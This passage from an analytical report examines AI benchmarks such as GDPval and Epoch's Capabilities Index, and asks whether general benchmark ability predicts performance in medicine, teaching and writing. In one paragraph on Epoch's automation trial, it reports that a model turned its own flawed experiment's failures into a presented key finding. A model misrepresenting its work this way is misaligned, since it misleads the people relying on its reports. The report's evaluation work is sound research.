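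The version of GDPval in that index is cheaper to run and has a different purpose, which is to rate models against one another. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public, five from each occupation. Models can use a command line and browse the web. Each gets one attempt at a task, and a panel of judges compares the results in pairs, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The comparisons produce Elo ratings, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1,600.

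In late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,830. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the order of these three is uncertain. Even if the 36-point gap between the two Claude models is real, Opus 5.5 would win only about 55% of comparisons between them.

No professional's work has a rating, so a model's rating of 1,866 doesn't show whether a head nurse would accept the care plan. Medicine also has little influence on the overall rating. Nurses, nurse practitioners and pharmacists account for 15 of the 220 tasks, so a model could become much worse at all 15 and lose only a few places in the ranking. Editors and journalists account for another ten. Labs may also have trained newer models on the tasks, which have been public since 2025.

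### Tasks from one workplace

In October 2026, staff at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The project grew out of one researcher's attempt to have AI agents do his job, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. Staff marked the results against a rubric based on the standard they expect of a colleague, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a top score of 65%, shared by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

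Epoch published a new round in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). When graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. None of the six models met the standard of an employee on any task, but two Claude models met the standard of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark results, but one of them did far better work for Epoch. A manager who relied on the index would have had no reason to choose that model. With so few tasks, large differences on two or three could account for most of the 17 points, and a law firm or a clinic might find a different gap or none. But the result does show that two models can tie on an average of many benchmarks and still differ greatly in a particular job.

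The models failed mostly through poor judgment, and grading against an answer key would catch few of their faults. In the research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's charts to follow, but it crammed so much into one graph that it was hard to read.

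Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% does not mean the models are 65% of the way to replacing staff, because the criteria they met may have been the easy ones. All of the work would have needed revision had a colleague submitted it. As in Harvey's legal test, models can earn a respectable average while finishing few tasks. Epoch's averages may also understate progress, since Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

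### The patient, the class and the follow-up

GDPval covers only work that one person can do at a computer and hand over as a file. It excludes physical work and tasks that depend on personal data, a company's own software, extensive unwritten know-how or communication between people. Each request also supplies the full context, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. They describe the benchmark as a limited first version, note that expert grading is expensive, and plan to add more interactive tasks.

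These limits matter more for nursing than for accounting. Suppose a model must use notes on an 80-year-old man with heart failure to write a page of instructions for him to take home. Two nurses could compare the model's page with a colleague's and agree on which is clearer, but they would not see whether the man weighs himself every morning, as instructed, or phones the clinic when his weight jumps by two kilos.

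Many nurses would also dispute that at least 60% of their work is digital, as GPT-4o's labels imply. To check the labels, Patwardhan and colleagues showed that occupations with more digital tasks also score higher on established measures of analytical work and lower on manual work. But a pattern across hundreds of occupations can hold even if the label for one of them is wrong. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes using a computer as just one task among many in most jobs. GDPval scores are therefore reasonable evidence of how well a model can handle a clinic's paperwork, but little evidence of how well it can care for patients.

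OpenAI could add teachers to GDPval by asking for lesson plans and worksheets and having experienced teachers compare them blind. This would fill the gap in the list of occupations, but it wouldn't measure much teaching. In StudentBench, experts' opinions of the models' lesson plans did not predict how much students learned. Grading a lesson plan also doesn't test how a teacher responds when half the class misunderstands the first example.

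Writing suits this kind of test better, because the document is often the whole product. An editor can judge an article by reading it, much as its readers will. But a reporter has to persuade people to talk before writing an article, and GDPval does not test that.

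## Whether general ability carries over to medicine, teaching and writing

A lab could defend its focus on coding and mathematics by arguing that one general ability drives a model's scores on almost everything. If that were true, a coding test would show roughly how good a model is at medicine or tutoring, and separate tests of those subjects would add little.

This defence combines three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The most modest is that general ability predicts how models rank on written tests in other subjects. A stronger claim is that it predicts how much a new release will improve in those subjects. The strongest is that it predicts what happens when patients, pupils and readers use the model.

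### How correlated scores produce a common factor

Suppose four models take tests in three subjects, with these invented scores:

| Model | Coding | Medicine | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 45 | 42 |
| B | 45 | 55 | 55 | 52 |
| C | 60 | 65 | 50 | 58 |
| D | 75 | 70 | 65 | 70 |

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. In this example, the correlation is 0.99 between coding and medicine, 0.83 between coding and writing, and 0.75 between medicine and writing. Factor analysis and a related method, principal component analysis, are used to find a few underlying dimensions that account for such correlations. One dimension accounts for about 91% of the variation here.

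If every pair of *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share of the variation that one dimension captures is:

share = [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*] ÷ *n*

If each pair of three tests has a correlation of 0.7, the first principal component explains 80% of the variance in scores. The calculation doesn't show why the scores rise together. The models may have one underlying skill, or their developers may have worked on all three subjects at once.

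The average ranks five of the six pairs of models correctly for writing, but it puts C above B even though B writes better. B and C have the closest averages, so a buyer is most likely to have trouble choosing between them.

### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale using 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded. Most models have taken only some of the benchmarks, so a plain average would favour those that took the easy ones. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index instead estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *α* for each benchmark:

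expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model at 150 on the index should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI estimates all the values in its index together, linking the benchmarks' scales through models tested on several of them. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1, each with a margin of about three points, so the gap is too small to rank them.

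The formula gives each model a single capability value across all subjects, so it assumes that ability carries over from one subject to another, which the labs' defence needs to prove. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model can get a low value despite being very capable in its own field. *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indexes for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, but none for medicine, teaching or writing. Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks for the cybersecurity index because the general index contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks.

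### What factor analyses find

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, using 96 model configurations with scores on all 12. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. By the formula above, one dimension should capture about 81% of the variation, and it captured 79%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one dimension captured 75% of the variation for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Its scores also come from Artificial Analysis, so it is only partly independent confirmation of Zhu's result.

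Zhu also tested whether general ability predicts scores on four benchmarks of work-like tasks, including GDPval. For each, a simple average of the other 11 benchmarks explained 77% of the variation between models. Three factors explained 81%, though the single average did better with some other prediction methods. This strongly supports the claim about rank, but the 11 benchmarks always included the other three work-like ones, so the study doesn't show that coding and mathematics alone would be enough to predict these scores.

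Release dates inflate these correlations, because newer models are better at nearly everything. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half the variation in the main factor. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the main factor accounted for 59.6% of the variation the benchmarks have in common, down from 74.5%, though the sample was too small to confirm the drop. The problem is greater in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which found strong positive correlations among models released from 2019 to 2025, a period so long that almost any test would rank a model from the end above one from the start.

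*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used individual answers from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. It compared how well held-back answers could be predicted from a single general factor and from a general factor plus a separate one for each benchmark. The single factor scored 0.90 and the combination scored 0.95, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each benchmark therefore measures something the general factor doesn't capture, though that could be a quirk of its questions rather than a useful skill.

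Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two explanations for the main factor in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The article finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, smaller dimension on which Claude models stood out. They were good at using computers and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits what Anthropic had worked on.

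The labs' defence depends more on this difference than on the size of the main factor. In a deep world, a lab that tests only coding misses little. But in a contingent world, medical scores keep up with coding scores only while someone works on medicine, and a lab that stopped testing medicine might not notice when they fell behind.

There is little evidence on writing. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains and found that one factor accounts for 81.5% of the variation. A check indicated that this factor was more than general capability. A lab might therefore learn a lot from one good creative test, but this result doesn't show that a coding test could replace it.

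### The study of 56 benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether benchmarks measure what their labels suggest. If they do, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped into four capabilities and seven aspects of safety. They dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings and compared the rest in pairs. They also checked whether assuming a single ability behind two benchmarks predicted a model's individual answers as accurately as assuming a separate ability for each.

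The capability labels did little to distinguish the tests. Results on reasoning tests agreed with results on knowledge tests about as closely as with results on other reasoning tests, and only summarisation results were distinct. Safety tests with the same label often gave conflicting results, so a general score is a poor substitute for safety tests.

The only medical test was MedQA, which was in the knowledge group. For pairs of tests in this group, one shared ability predicted the answers almost as well as two separate ones, so passing a medical exam seems to depend mostly on the same ability as passing other knowledge tests. But Desai and colleagues left out tests with several turns of conversation and tests that need human markers, so the finding may not extend to a medical consultation. They also had no test of teaching. They acknowledge that they did not remove the general factor before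 comparing the labels, so that factor may have hidden smaller differences between subjects.

The two summarisation tests were the closest to a test of writing. Both count the word pairs that a model's summary shares with a reference summary, which may be why their results differed from those of the other tests.

The method of marking also matters. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did. But all the tests graded by a model were refusal tests, so the effect of the marking is hard to separate from the effect of the subject. Still, a model grades HealthBench and a program marks most coding tests, so if their results disagree, the marking may be part of the reason.

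### Predicting rank on medical and teaching tests

Epoch's index can be compared with medical scores directly. The Korean company NAVER, in its *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), tested general-purpose models on several medical benchmarks under the same conditions. Seven of them also have a value on the index:

| Model | Epoch index | MedXpertQA (exam questions) | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
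| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 62.3% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 59.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 71.3% | 49.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 51.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 150.5 | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 147.2 | 51.1% | 52.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 142.4 | 58.6% | 42.0% |

The index has a rank correlation of 0.64 with the exam and 0.68 with HealthBench Professional, while the two medical tests have a correlation of only 0.18 with each other. With only seven models, none of these figures is statistically significant, but they suggest that a general index can predict a medical score better than another medical test does. Medmarks also supports the claim about rank. Warner and colleagues found that larger models had higher average win rates on medical questions with checkable answers, from 0.37 for the smallest group to 0.55 for the largest open models. Commercial models reached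 0.65.

A sceptic could argue that general ability does not predict medical performance among the models that buyers compare most closely. In September, OpenAI published HealthBench Professional and Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores for six recent models. The rank correlation between the two is 0.09, so the index is almost no help in predicting which of these models does best on the health test.

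A defender of a general index could answer that the six models are too similar for the test to rank reliably. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol four points ahead of Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench Professional, while NAVER, which used a different grader and did not correct for length, put Opus 5 almost three points ahead. If two careful measurements disagree about the order, we can't expect a general index to match either of them.

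Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the teaching benchmark TutorBench, although the newer model scores at least eight points higher on Epoch's index. That gap is larger than any between the leading models, so even a large difference in general ability can fail to predict which model ranks higher.

### Predicting the size of gains

The scores that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra cover two upgrades, one of its own models and one of Anthropic's:

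| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 60.9 to 61.2 | 62.1 to 65.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 37.3% to 57.9% | 44.5% to 55.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 72.7% to 74.1% | 69.9% to 67.4% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main (coding) | 47.5% to 53.3% | 53.5% to 50.9% |
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5% to 63.4% | 60.9% to 58.1% |

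OpenAI's model gained 20.6 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.9 on HealthBench Professional (4.2 after the later correction). Anthropic's model gained 3.6 points on the general index and lost 2.8 on the health test.

Points on different tests aren't equivalent, but Epoch's formula allows a rough comparison. It can be rearranged as:

ln[score ÷ (1 − score)] = *α*(*C* − *D*)

If one capability determines the scores on both tests, an upgrade should change the left-hand side of the equation in proportion to each test's slope. For OpenAI's models, the left-hand side rises by 0.84 on Terminal-Bench and 0.12 on HealthBench Professional. Terminal-Bench's slope would therefore have to be about seven times as steep as HealthBench Professional's, or nearly five times with the corrected health score. That is possible, but the slopes for WeirdML and ARC-AGI differ by a factor of only 2.6.

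For Anthropic's models, the left-hand side rises by 0.45 on Terminal-Bench and falls by 0.12 on HealthBench Professional. A single capability can't produce that result if both slopes are positive, so either something else changed between the models or the measurements are inaccurate.

With 525 conversations, chance alone could produce a fall of 2.8 points, so measurement error is a serious possibility. OpenAI also let Opus 5 answer the questions that Fable 5.1 refused. Opus 5 scored 56.4% overall, so its answers could have lowered the result, but they probably don't explain all of the fall. To do so, Opus 5 would have had to answer about 62% of the questions, assuming that Fable 5.1 was as good as Fable 5 and that Opus 5 did as well on the refused questions as on the rest.

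Anthropic's own results are mixed. Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5 on HealthBench, but lower than Mythos 5 on HealthBench Professional.

Fable 5.1 also lost points on DeepSWE and FrontierCode. These losses could be evidence that single tests are noisy and that an average is a better guide. They also weaken the case for relying on coding tests, since a gain on one did not carry over to the others.

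Training experiments give clearer evidence than these two upgrades. NAVER trained Gemma 4 31B on several kinds of medical task, including simulated consultations. Its HealthBench Professional score rose from 42.0% to 59.2%, while its score on the MedXpertQA exam stayed at 58.6%. NAVER's *KMed-31B Technical Report* also cites an earlier project in which similar training raised a model's score on difficult HealthBench conversations from 9.5% to 33.2% but lowered its MedXpertQA score from 22.4% to 17.6%. Training can therefore greatly improve a model's scores on medical conversations without raising its exam scores.

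NAVER's model remained behind Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional, so general ability may still set the level that a model reaches without special training. But a lab would need a medical test to find out how much special training could improve the model.

Gains in general ability do not always carry over to writing. Epoch's index of general ability rose from 149.6 for GPT-5.1 to 153.3 for GPT-5.2, but OpenAI's chief executive admitted that the company had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing.

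### Predicting results when people use a model

The evidence that general ability carries over is weakest for what happens when people use a model. In StudentBench, students learned about as much with Gemma 4 31B as with Claude Opus 5, although the two models are 19 points apart on Epoch's index, almost the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In the Oxford medical trial, models that could name the right condition when given a full description did not help people name it themselves.

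These tasks may have been too easy to show a stronger model's advantage. Gemma may already have all the knowledge needed for an hour of admissions test practice, and a harder course might show a difference between the two models. The models in the Oxford trial are also old.

Both arguments are plausible, but a sceptic can reply that many people bring a chatbot this kind of ordinary problem. If a small model already knows enough to help them, a model that scores higher in coding and mathematics won't help them much more. How the model asks questions, explains and holds back may matter more, and the tests behind a general index mostly don't measure that. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* says that most benchmarking has covered relatively narrow tasks, such as fixing bugs, solving mathematics problems and writing reports.

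Researchers could test the claim directly by randomly assigning people to an older or a newer model from the same lab, with the same instructions and interface. If general ability carries over, people with the newer model should make better medical decisions or remember more of a lesson. StudentBench comes closest to this design. In it, Claude Opus 4.8 produced a larger average gain as a tutor than the newer Opus 5.
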